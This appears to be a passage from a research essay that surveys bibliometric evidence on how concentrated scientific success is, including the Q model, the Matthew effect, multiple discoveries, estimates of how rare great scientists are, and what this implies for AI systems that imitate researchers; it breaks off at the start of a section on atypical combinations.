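In medicine, researchers in the most productive group wrote 50 times as many papers as those with only one and had 115 times as many hits, or 2.3 times as many per paper. The equal-odds rule is a good approximation for most researchers at this level of success, but it fails for the most productive, who both publish more and succeed more often per paper.

Co-authorship explains part of this, but when the researchers divided credit among authors, the top 6.3% still had 47% of the most-cited papers. Van den Besselaar and Sandström conclude that pressure to publish more is good for science, but their data do not establish this because the comparison is between different people. A scientist pushed to write twice as many papers may not behave like one who does so unprompted.

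Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2010), in *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities*, reached a similar result for 26,000 Italian university scientists. A scientist's citations, adjusted for field and year, rose as the number of papers raised to the power 1.248, so someone with twice as many papers had about 2.4 times as many citations.

Heavy tails alone could produce most of this pattern, even though it looks like strong evidence for higher hit rates. Suppose every paper in the country came from one lognormal distribution, as wide as that of the American physics papers. A typical author of ten papers would then have about 16 times the citations of a typical author of one, because most papers are not hits but a set of ten often includes one. Citations would grow as the number of papers raised to a power of about 1.2, without any difference in ability.

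Another comparison by Abramo and colleagues avoids the problem by giving each paper a percentile rank from 0 to 100 among papers of the same field and year, so that one very highly cited paper could not dominate an author's average. When they ranked scientists by this average, the most productive tenth were still about 21 percentile points above their colleagues, and they came out ahead in 160 of the 165 specialities. This is better evidence that prolific scientists write better-cited papers, although it does not separate the effect of their ability from that of their resources or collaborators.

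### Nobel laureates

Prizes measure success without depending directly on citation counts. *Consistency pays off in science* (Erkol, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) tested how well different measures pick out 162 Nobel laureates from about 10,000 other scientists in physics, chemistry and medicine. It scored each measure from 0 to 1, on a scale where random guessing would score 0.01 to 0.02.

The number of papers was the worst guide, at 0.03 in physics, 0.13 in chemistry and 0.06 in medicine. Citations of the single best paper did better, at 0.24 to 0.49. Measures that give more weight to many well-cited papers than to one very highly cited paper did best. One of these, the researchers' own E-index, scored 0.44 in physics, 0.53 in chemistry and 0.75 in medicine. Winning the prize attracts citations, so the researchers repeated the test using only work that preceded the prize-winning paper, and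 the number of papers again did little better than chance.

This test could include only 65 of the laureates because the other 97 had fewer than ten earlier papers on record. The records are incomplete, but most laureates seem not to have needed many attempts before their great success.

The Q parameter has a mixed record. Sinatra and colleagues found that it identified laureates better than total citations, the best paper or the number of papers did. In the test by Erkol and colleagues, it scored only 0.08 to 0.26 for full careers, but a variant that used all citations instead of only those from the first ten years scored 0.30 to 0.67. The ranking of citation measures evidently depends on details of the data. But both groups found that the number of papers was the least informative measure overall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that leading scientists differ only in how much they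 publish.

This consistency is relative, because even a single laureate's papers are cited extremely unequally. In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) collected the Google Scholar records of 15 laureates, from Einstein to recent winners. On average, the top 10% of a laureate's articles received 71% of the citations and the top 1% received 30%, while the bottom half shared 2.7%. Einstein's 498 articles had about 200,000 citations. The five or so most cited averaged about 16,000 each, and those in the bottom half averaged 12.

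This is much more unequal than the Q model implies. With the variance of p fitted to the physicists, the top 10% of one person's papers should hold about 38% of the citations. To reach 71%, the variance would have to be nearly four times as large. Differences in the records explain some of the gap, since Google Scholar counts citations from all sources over any length of time and lists many minor items. The 15 laureates were also hand-picked, and people often win the prize because of one extraordinary success. Even so, the figures suggest that luck, or the choice of problem, varies more between a great scientist's papers than the Q model allows.

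### Consequences for an imitator

If leading scientists had more successes only because they published more, a system that wrote papers of ordinary quality could match them by writing enough papers and recognising its successes. This is nearly true at the Swedish level of success, where ordinary researchers have two or three hits per 100 papers. A quantilizer with q = 0.02 and an accurate score would select mostly hits, and hidden harm could rise by at most a factor of 50.

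Hit rate matters more for rarer achievements. An imitator of the median physicist would have the same distribution of luck as everyone else, but its smaller Q would reduce the value of every paper. This disadvantage grows as the target gets more exceptional, so the number of ordinary papers needed to match a top scientist's best paper depends heavily on how good that paper is. The attempts would also have to be as varied as separate projects, because a thousand versions of one idea would mostly succeed or fail together.

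Imitating a high-Q scientist directly would raise the hit rate, but selection would still be necessary. A perfect imitation of a laureate's whole output would include the half that almost nobody cites, and only about one in a hundred articles would resemble the work that made the laureate famous.

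## How much of the concentration belongs to the person

Sinatra and colleagues inferred each scientist's Q parameter from citations, but citations depend on fame as well as the quality of the work. If fame accounts for much of Q, scientists differ less in ability than in Q. Part of a leading scientist's success would then come from her name, her laboratory and her colleagues, and a model trained on her writing would not reproduce that part.

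### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that eminent scientists get too much credit for a contribution and unknown scientists get too little for a comparable one. He named this the Matthew effect after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have much receive more. His evidence came largely from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who are credible witnesses because they benefited from the effect. A laureate in chemistry told her that people who saw his name on a paper tended to forget the other authors.

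Honoured scientists also get better facilities, which help them do more work and earn more credit. Attention builds on itself in the same way. Merton cites an estimate that a chemist reads only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals, so whether a paper is read at all can depend on whether chemists recognise the author's name.

*The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (Merton, 1988) describes a case that comes close to an experiment. The population geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby wrote two papers together, each serving as senior author of one, and a journal published them back to back. Lewontin's paper received about 525 citations and Hubby's about 310, even though they had shared the work on both. The two men attributed the difference to the Matthew effect, since Lewontin was much better known to the geneticists who read the papers. But Hubby's paper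 described a method and Lewontin's gave the results, and the results may have interested more people.

Prizes also exaggerate differences because their number is limited. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Merton used the phrase "the 41st chair" for people of equal merit who never got one, such as Descartes and Molière. Gibbs, Mendeleev and Avery never won a Nobel Prize. A list of laureates therefore separates scientists into two groups, although their achievements may differ only gradually.

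### Unequal success from equal starts

Feedback alone can produce a heavy tail, as Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, showed with a simple game. Each scientist has an urn containing one red ball and one black ball, and draws at random. A red ball is a success. She puts it back with an extra red ball, so her chance of success rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4, and so on. A black ball ends her game. The share of scientists with at least n successes is

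1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

Half of the scientists never succeed, and 1% succeed 99 times or more. If the chance of success stayed at 1/2, only about one in 6 × 10²⁹ would reach 99 successes. The share with exactly n successes is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which falls approximately as n⁻² when n is large, as in Lotka's law. Since all these scientists start out identical, Lotka's law alone is not evidence that real scientists differ in ability.

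If success breeds success, a group of scientists should become more unequal as it ages. Allison and Stewart (1974), in *Productivity Differences Among Scientists*, tested this with a survey of about 2,000 American scientists and found support for it among chemists, physicists and mathematicians. But they compared older and younger scientists at a single time. When Allison and two colleagues later followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists over time, as Merton reports, inequality in papers grew with age but inequality in citations did not. This is hard to reconcile with the Matthew effect, which is primarily about recognition. The later study also showed mathematically that feedback need not increase inequality if it is equally strong for everyone, but does if some people benefit from it more than others. Growing inequality therefore suggests that scientists or their positions differ, not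 only that early luck compounds.

The clearest evidence that luck compounds comes from research funding. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared early-career researchers in the Netherlands who had narrowly won a grant with those who had narrowly missed one. The two groups had almost identical review scores, but the winners received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years, partly because the losers applied less often for further grants.

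Outside such comparisons, resources and talent are hard to separate because they tend to go together. Zuckerman found that 49% of future American laureates who worked at universities did their prize-winning research at five institutions, which employed under 3% of the country's faculty. These universities may have made good scientists better. They also seem to have recognised talent early, since they kept 70% of the future laureates they had trained but only 28% of their other doctoral graduates.

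### Simkin's simulation without talent

In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) applied feedback to the Q model. He started from earlier work on misprints that spread between reference lists, which suggested that authors copy about 80% of their citations. In his simulation, 1,000 scientists publish 25 papers each, and the first 25,000 citations fall on these papers at random. In each later round, authors mostly copy citations from the round before, and they copy more readily from scientists who already have many citations. One citation in ten is a self-citation, and twenty rounds represent ten years.

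All scientists in the simulation were equally able. In a typical run, however, one had three of the 25 most-cited papers and another had two. If a paper's success did not depend on its author, the chance of anyone having three would be about 0.2%, but it happened in more than half of the runs. The simulated careers also resembled those of the physicists whose records were used to develop the Q model.

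The simulation shows that something like Q can arise without talent, but not that it did. Simkin chose the copying rule himself, and he added self-citations to make the results fit the data better. A direct test would make a scientist more famous without changing the quality of her papers. Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang (2014) came close to this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, using appointments as an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a major honour in American biomedicine. They compared papers that the scientists had published before their appointment with similar papers by scientists who were not chosen. Citations rose slightly and briefly after the appointment, and the effect was larger for scientists who had been less prominent beforehand. One honour is a small part of a reputation built over decades, but an effect of this size makes it harder to attribute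 most of Q to fame.

### Prizes as a check on citations

Simkin also argues that citations are a poor way to identify great mathematicians. A list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists includes only six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and omits Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem.

But the list covers all fields, and mathematicians cite one another so rarely that only 0.93% of them qualify. Simkin points out that 27% of the Abel winners do, about 29 times the share expected by chance. The check is therefore good evidence against using citations to compare mathematicians with biologists, but only weak evidence against using them to compare mathematicians with each other.

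*Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (Simkin, 2020) reports a correlation of only 0.19 between having a high Q and winning a Nobel Prize. Simkin suggests that Q measures marketing ability rather than quality. He estimated from published graphs that the sample contained 25 laureates and about 2,890 other scientists, and that five of the laureates were among the 25 scientists with the highest Q. However, chance would put only 0.2 laureates in that top 25, and all 25 laureates were in roughly the top quarter of the sample. The correlation is low mainly because a measure has to be extremely accurate to pick out fewer than one person in a hundred. Some of the 20 scientists in the top 25 without a Nobel Prize may also belong in Merton's "41st chair", his term for the position of those who merit such an honor but never receive it.

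### Persistence over a career

Kwiek and Szymula, in *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, followed 320,564 scientists from 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years. They ranked them by productivity within their disciplines at three career stages, giving more credit for papers in prestigious journals. Of those in the top tenth in mid-career, 52% had been there early in their careers, and 0.5% had come from the bottom tenth. If rank at one stage were unrelated to rank at the next, both figures would be 10%. Between mid-career and late career, the corresponding figures were 54% and 1.4%.

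Persistent productivity rules out pure luck but not cumulative advantage. In Price's urn game, a scientist with nine successes has a 91% chance of another, while a newcomer has a 50% chance, so productivity persists there too. Kwiek and Szymula discuss both this explanation and the "sacred spark" hypothesis, that scientists differ from the start in ability and motivation, and their data fit both. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up, and about half of those who start publishing stop within a decade.

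An earlier version of the study helps a little because it compares the effects of a scientist's own record and her employer. In medicine, Kwiek and Szymula found that a position at one of the world's 200 leading research institutions raised a late-career scientist's odds of being in the top fifth by 36%. Having been in the top fifth in mid-career multiplied those odds by eleven. Current resources, at least as reflected in an employer's rank, explain much less than past output. But past output may reflect earlier luck and resources.

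In *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026) compared two consecutive five-year periods for about 4,400 researchers. The researchers' rank by number of papers was stable, but their rank by citations per paper varied much more. This is some evidence against both a fixed Q and a dominant effect of reputation, since either should make a scientist's high average persist from one period to the next. However, averages over a few papers are noisy and would vary even if Q were constant.

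### Multiple discovery

Citations and productivity do not show what would have happened without a particular scientist. Multiple discoveries offer some evidence, because if two people independently make the same discovery, it would have been made even if one of them had not been there. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the surrounding culture has supplied its components.

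Price later compared discoverers to blindfolded people picking apples from a tree. If 1,000 people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, some apples will have several hands on them and others none. The number of hands per apple follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events:

share of discoveries made by k people = μᵏe⁻ᵘ / k!, with u = μ

Here μ is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery. With μ = 1, 37% of possible discoveries are never made, 37% are made once and 26% are made more than once. Multiple discoveries are common in this model, but no discovery is inevitable.

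The model also gives an estimate of how much science would lose without a particular discoverer. Because people in the model work independently, the number of others who make the same discovery also averages 1, so there is a 37% chance that nobody else makes it. On these assumptions, science would lose a little over a third of a scientist's discoveries without her, and the rest might arrive later.

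Merton worked with Elinor Barber on a collection of 264 multiple discoveries, which he described in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). The table compares their distribution with a Poisson distribution with μ = 1 for the same total.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson model, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

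Simonton, the advocate of the equal-odds rule, fitted the same model to a longer list in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979) and got an average (μ) somewhat below 1. He concluded that chance explains the pattern better than inevitability does. If discoveries were close to inevitable, μ would be high and large multiples would be common. With μ = 5, for example, more discoveries would have five discoverers than two, but pairs are by far the most common multiples in the records.

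The model fits worst for discoveries with five or more discoverers, where Merton had four times as many cases as it predicts. One likely reason is that some discoveries are much easier than others. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have an average of 1.9 discoverers and the other half only 0.1. The overall average is still 1, and 29% of discoveries are multiples, close to the original 26%. But in the difficult half, 95% of the discoveries that anyone makes have a single discoverer, and this half supplies less than 1% of all multiples. A list of multiples is therefore almost no evidence about the discoveries most likely to require a genius.

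The records are also biased in both directions. They overcount multiples when historians treat loosely similar achievements as the same discovery. They miss multiples when scientists abandon their work because a rival has published first, and Merton thought that many apparently unique discoveries were of this kind. The Matthew effect hides others. One laureate told Zuckerman about a man who had an idea but could not find anyone to test it. Three other people later did the experiment and won a Nobel Prize, and the man with the idea became "a footnote".

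Merton thought genius was compatible with multiples, in which two or more scientists independently make the same discovery. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiples, and that the other discoverers were 30 different people. No one else came close to making all of Kelvin's discoveries in these cases. On Merton's view, a genius is someone who does alone what would otherwise take many other scientists.

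A discovery can also be likely for science as a whole but very unlikely for any one person. If a group of 10,000 researchers makes a given discovery once every ten years on average, the chance that a particular researcher makes it on a particular working day is about one in 25 million. So even if multiples are frequent, a model of ordinary research behaviour would not necessarily produce the discovery often.

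### When science loses its leading researchers

Deaths and dismissals offer a more direct test, because they remove scientists for reasons unrelated to their colleagues' work. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 leading American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. It compared their co-authors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had survived. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was largest for those who worked on topics similar to the star's, and it depended little on whether they had worked in the same place. This suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt them more than losing access to a well-funded department.

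A fall of 5% to 8% is modest for the loss of such a prominent collaborator, but it measures only the star's influence on other people and excludes the discoveries the star would have made.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the research fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died during their careers. After a star's death, collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were especially likely to become highly cited. Some of the stars' dominance therefore depended on people capable of important work staying out of their fields.

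A much larger and grimmer case began in 1933, when the Nazi government started dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, including about one in seven physicists and nearly one in five mathematicians. Some departments lost many people and others none. Fabian Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found no measurable fall in the productivity of scientists who stayed in departments that had lost colleagues, even outstanding ones.

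Students suffered much more. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a mathematics faculty raised a doctoral student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10.

The dismissals also harmed the departments themselves. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with wartime bombing, which destroyed university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by about 0.05. The departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals was still visible almost half a century later. Losing the most eminent scientists was especially damaging.

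This is strong evidence that people matter more than buildings. The colleagues who remained were no less productive, so the missing output seems to be work that would have been done by the people who left and by the good successors whom the weakened departments failed to attract. Science as a whole may have lost less than these departments did, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad.

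These studies also concern a fairly broad elite. Azoulay and his colleagues drew their stars from roughly the top 5% of American life scientists, and findings about that group may not hold for a one-in-a-million scientist.

### The Ortega hypothesis

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset claimed in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that science advances largely through the work of mediocre people, each occupied with a narrow task. Jonathan and Stephen Cole named this claim in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) and tested it by examining whose research physicists cite. Physicists, including those who were not eminent themselves, disproportionately cited work by a small group of eminent physicists. The Coles concluded that most scientists contribute little to progress, and that science might advance just as fast with fewer of them.

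*Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Lutz Bornmann, Félix de Moya Anegón and Loet Leydesdorff, 2010) similarly found that the most highly cited papers cite earlier highly cited work more often than ordinary papers do. This supports the opposing view, that great work builds mainly on other great work.

Both tests assume that authors cite what they used. If authors copy references and favour famous names, the contributions of ordinary scientists will look smaller than they were. Citations probably omit routine measurements, failed attempts that steer others away from a dead end, and methods so familiar that nobody cites their source. The natural experiments partly avoid this problem. They contradict the strongest version of Ortega's claim, since German departments could not easily replace the people they had lost. But the newcomers who entered a field after its star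 scientist died show that the ability to do important work is more widespread than the distribution of credit suggests.

The Coles' proposal for a smaller profession also requires someone to know in advance which scientists it can do without. In their sample of 120 university physicists, 30 had published little at the start of their careers, and five of those 30 later became highly productive.

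## How rare history's most transformative scientists are

Scientists like Newton, Darwin and Einstein are much rarer than the stars whom Azoulay and his colleagues studied. How much rarer depends on how many scientists count as transformative and how many people they are compared with. Both numbers are open to dispute.

### Counting researchers

The world had 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), which uses UNESCO's data. That makes about 12 million in a population of 8.1 billion. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. The number grew by 4.4% a year from 2015 to 2023.

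Broader definitions give much larger totals. In *How many researchers are there in the world?* (2021), Ayan, Haak and Ginther used UNESCO figures for the mid-2010s to count about 14 million full-time equivalents, including technicians, managers and clerks who work directly on research and development. They also took an American survey that asks graduates what they do at work and scaled its results to other countries by their numbers of graduates. They estimated that 35 million people do research or development as their main activity, and 97 million as a main or secondary activity. They call this extrapolation a thought experiment, and it includes many people who develop products and never publish.

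Counts of authors have the opposite problem, because they include anyone who publishes once. Ioannidis and colleagues found 15 million authors for 1996–2011. Of these, 58% published in only one of the sixteen years, and 8%, or about 1.2 million, published in at least eight. The largest count, reported by Wang and Barabási in *The Science of Science* (2021), includes over 53 million authors from all branches of science over the past century, though databases sometimes split one person into two or merge two people with the same name.

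### Whether most scientists are alive today

In a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, Price estimated that 80 to 90 percent of all scientists in history were still alive. He therefore thought it mattered little that comparing Newton with today's researchers leaves out all the scientists who have died.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the number of people who enter science each year doubles every T years, and each lives for another L years. Then

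share of all scientists who are alive = 1 − 2^(−L/T)

If the number of scientists doubles at a steady rate, half of all scientists who have ever lived started work within the most recent doubling period. If that period is 15 years and scientists live for 45 years after starting work, their remaining life spans three doublings, so 87.5% of all scientists who have ever lived are alive now.

Price measured a doubling time of 10 to 15 years for scientific output, and *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) gives a best fit of 11.8 years. But these figures describe papers, and the number of scientists may grow more slowly. For *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Gastfriend therefore collected figures on doctorates from five countries, including the United States and China. The number awarded each year had doubled roughly every 18 years since 1961. He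 assumed that scientists finish a doctorate at 27 and die at 80, and found that 90% of scientists were alive. The formula gives 87% under the same assumptions. He left out everyone before 1900, but if the profession has doubled every 16 years, they make up about 0.5% of the total.

The claim holds only while growth continues. Price expected growth to stop within a century, because otherwise scientists would outnumber people. It has not stopped yet. Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026) found in *Growth of global science* that the number of university researchers in 47 countries roughly doubled between 2000 and 2021.

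Dead researchers therefore add little to the denominator, but people who have left research add more. Growth of 4.4% a year means doubling every 16 years. If every researcher stayed for 35 years, 78% of those who ever did research would be working now, and the historical total would be about 15 million. If the typical stay were ten years, the total would be 34 million. A count of 53 million authors is plausible because many people do research only briefly.

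### Counting great scientists

By the end of 2025, about 660 people had won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine. The list has an official selection procedure, but it omits most mathematicians and geologists and everyone who died before 1901, including Darwin.

The political scientist Charles Murray covered a longer period in *Human Accomplishment* (2003). For each field he listed the people named in histories and encyclopaedias, kept those who appeared in at least half of the sources, and scored each from 1 to 100 by how much attention they received. His inventory covers 800 BC to 1950 and contains 4,002 "significant figures", about 1,400 of them in science, mathematics, medicine and technology. The method relies on a consensus rather than one historian's taste, but historians read each other, so the consensus may partly reflect a habit of mentioning the same names.

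A list of people who founded or remade a whole field is much shorter. About ten people have the top score in one of Murray's eight scientific fields. They include Darwin in biology, Lavoisier in chemistry, and Newton and Einstein, who tie in physics. This list leaves out Maxwell and Mendel, and a more generous one might have thirty names.

A list of history's most transformative scientists has no obvious cutoff, because a heavy-tailed distribution has no gap between the great and the merely excellent. The physicist Lev Landau ranked physicists on a logarithmic scale, with each whole step representing a tenfold difference in contribution. He put Newton at 0, Einstein at 0.5 and the founders of quantum mechanics, such as Bohr and Heisenberg, at 1. By his ranking, Newton contributed ten times as much as Bohr or Heisenberg, even though all three would be on a very short list.

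### The range of answers

The table divides four denominators by four numerators. The 3 million persistent authors are the 1.2 million who published in at least half of the years from 1996 to 2011, plus a rough allowance for earlier and later generations. The figure for everyone ever born, 117 billion, comes from Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*

| Compared with | Murray's 1,400 | 660 Nobel laureates | 30 founders | 10 founders |
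|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent authors (3 million) | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Researchers, all history (15 million) | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Published authors (53 million) | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 5.3 million |
| Everyone ever born (117 billion) | 1 in 84 million | 1 in 180 million | 1 in 3.9 billion | 1 in 12 billion |

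How rare great scientists are among all scientists depends most on the definition of greatness, which changes the estimate by a factor of 140. The definition of a scientist changes it by a factor of 18. Comparing great scientists with all of humanity changes it far more, since there have been nearly 8,000 times as many people as researchers.

The table also compares people from different periods. Murray's inventory ends in 1950, and everyone on the short list started work before then, but nearly all of the 15 million researchers started later. With a doubling time of 16 years, only about 670,000 people had begun research by 1950. Relative to that number, ten founders are one in 67,000, and Murray's significant figures are about one in 480. The figure of one in 1.5 million is right only if no scientist since 1950 belongs on the list.

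### Why early geniuses look common

The mismatch gets worse further back. The world had perhaps a few hundred scientists in the middle of the eighteenth century, and probably fewer when Newton published the *Principia* in 1687. A 16-year doubling time implies about 75,000 by 1905, when Einstein published his theory of special relativity. If one in every few hundred scientists were still a Newton, tens of thousands of Newtons would be at work now. At a rate of one in 75,000, there would be about 160 Einsteins.

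Part of the explanation is that early scientists had more left to discover. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange reportedly called Newton the greatest of geniuses and also the luckiest, because there is only one system of the world to discover. There are only so many fields to found, and other people often make the same discovery independently, so for some founders, being early may have mattered as much as being exceptional. Early scientists may also have been more committed on average than today's researchers, because few people had the education and leisure for science and hardly anyone took it up as an ordinary job.

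Because the number of Nobel Prizes is limited, great scientists can seem rarer as the profession grows. No more than three people can share a prize, and the three scientific prizes now produce about eight laureates a year. If careers last 35 years and the profession grows 4.4% a year, about 660,000 people enter research annually, and about one in 80,000 of them will win if the number of laureates stays the same. In the late 1920s, when the profession was about a sixty-fourth of its present size and there were about four laureates a year, the figure was one in 2,600, but this thirty-fold difference isn't evidence of a change in ability.

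Fame also takes time. Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but biologists recognised their importance only in 1900, sixteen years after his death. By Wang and Barabási's count, he left just seven scientific publications, so he wouldn't have stood out for his productivity either. Even living scientists now wait longer for recognition. Santo Fortunato and colleagues (2014) found in *Growing Time Lag Threatens Nobels* that 11% of Nobel Prizes in physics before 1940 came more than twenty years after the discovery, compared with 60% since 1985. In a profession that doubles every 16 years, almost three-quarters of all scientists who ever worked started within the past thirty years. If reputations take thirty years to settle, current lists could be missing most of the great scientists who have already begun work, and the true fraction of scientists who are great could be up to three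 or four times as high.

Larger teams also make great individual scientists harder to identify. The average number of authors per paper has risen from a little over one to about four in a century, according to *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing*. A modern discovery as important as relativity might have no single author for a historian to add to the list.

Europeans and men are overrepresented on the lists. Murray placed 97% of scientific accomplishment in Europe and North America, and only about 2% of his significant figures were women. Women make up about 4% of Nobel laureates in science but 31% of the world's researchers. The UN Statistics Division reports that eastern and south-eastern Asia now has as many researchers as Europe and North America combined. Some of the difference comes from bias in awarding credit. For example, Otto Hahn received the 1944 chemistry prize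 for nuclear fission without Lise Meitner, who had worked with him for decades and helped explain the result. But much of it reflects who was allowed to do science, so even a fair list of past achievements would contain few women.

### Talent that never reached science

Exclusion from science changes the ratio most when the founders are compared with everyone ever born. The 117 billion people in the last row of the table include infants who died and the great majority who never learned to read. If only one person in a hundred ever had a realistic chance to do science, the ten founders would represent about one in 120 million of the people who had that chance, instead of one in 12 billion of everyone born.

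The best evidence on lost talent concerns inventors. Alex Bell and colleagues (2019) linked the patent records of 1.2 million inventors to tax data in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Differences in mathematics scores at about the age of eight explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. Exposure to inventors appears to matter as well as ability. Children who moved to areas with many inventors in a particular technology were more likely to invent in that technology, and girls were influenced only by the number of women inventors.

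Bell and colleagues estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families. They call these missing inventors "lost Einsteins". The data don't fully support the name, since most patents are minor and the study cannot show how many of the missing inventors would have been outstanding. However, the study did find that patents by inventors from under-represented groups were cited about as often as other people's. If only the most gifted overcame the barriers, their patents should have been cited more often, so the barriers seem to exclude exceptional people as well as ordinary ones.

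Losses across countries are probably greater. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those from low-income countries later published about a third fewer mathematics papers than contestants with the same scores from rich countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has 88 researchers per million people, compared with 4,358 in Europe and North America. If the whole world matched Europe and North America, it would have about three times as many researchers.

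These findings suggest that the potential for scientific genius is less rare than it seemed, but they don't change how rare genius is among people who did research. A model learns from what people wrote, and people who never had the chance to do science left no papers. The rows of the table that count researchers and authors are therefore more relevant to a model than the last row.

### Whether major discoveries per researcher have fallen

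Even the rows for researchers and authors are based on the assumption that great work was equally likely at all times. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that sustaining the same rate of progress takes more and more research. They divided the growth rate of some result, such as crop yields, by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending and wages. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed. In the best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip has grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

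Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) objects that this compares a percentage increase in transistors with an absolute increase in researchers. At 35% a year, density grows about 160,000-fold in forty years. By the end, each researcher was adding about 9,000 times as many transistors to a chip every year as a researcher in 1971. Whether that counts as decline depends on whether a doubling is worth the same at any starting density. Neither measure counts discoveries, and steady 35% growth could come from thousands of small improvements.

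In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure something closer to discovery. Their CD index scores a paper by what later papers cite. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the original but none of the original's references, because the original seems to have replaced what came before. It counts as −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores. Across 45 million papers, the average index fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

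Critics attribute much of the fall to the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later citations of those references, so any citation of the paper gives it a perfect score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Vincent Holst and colleagues, 2024) found that such papers were much more common in the early years, and that most of the decline disappeared without them. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists have also grown longer, which makes later papers more likely to cite both the original and something on its list. Park and his colleagues replied that a decline remains after they exclude papers without references. The size of the fall is therefore in serious doubt, and the index is weak evidence that science has become less original.

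Park and colleagues also reported that the number of highly disruptive papers per year had stayed about the same. If the number of landmark discoveries is constant while the profession doubles every 16 years, a researcher's chance of making one falls by a factor of about 75 in a century. The errors in the database could affect this count too, but scientists' own judgments suggest a similar pattern. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen (2018), in *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, asked scientists to choose the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. Physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to 1930s most highly. In chemistry and medicine, scientists rated later discoveries slightly higher, but the improvement was far smaller than the growth in the number of scientists.

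Tijssen and colleagues found that annual publications per university researcher rose from 2.0 in 2000 to 3.3 in 2021. Landmarks are therefore becoming rarer per paper even faster than per researcher.

### A reasonable range

Somewhere between one in 5,000 and one in 80,000 researchers to date have been scientists of Nobel rank. For scientists like Newton, Darwin and Einstein, the range is about one in 70,000 to one in 5 million. One in a million is a fair round figure if we count ten to thirty founders among all researchers to date.

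The range is wide mostly because "great" and "scientist" can be defined in different ways, which better data would not change. The main factual uncertainty is how many people like Einstein are among the roughly 96% of researchers who started after 1950. If the proportion is the same as in earlier generations, the rate is close to one in 70,000. If there are none, the rate is already below one in a million on the shortest list, and it falls further with each new generation of researchers.

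## Unusual combinations of prior knowledge as a source of high-impact work

An outstanding paper does not always need an author like Einstein, who may be one in a million. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation as making new combinations of existing materials, and many researchers have since explained discoveries the same way. If they are right, some important results are within reach of anyone who knows two bodies of work that nobody has yet connected. A language model is trained on text from more fields than any person has read, so we might expect it to be better at making these connections than the people it imitates.

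### Measuring how unusual a combination is

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, inferred what a paper combines from its reference list. Their method has four steps:

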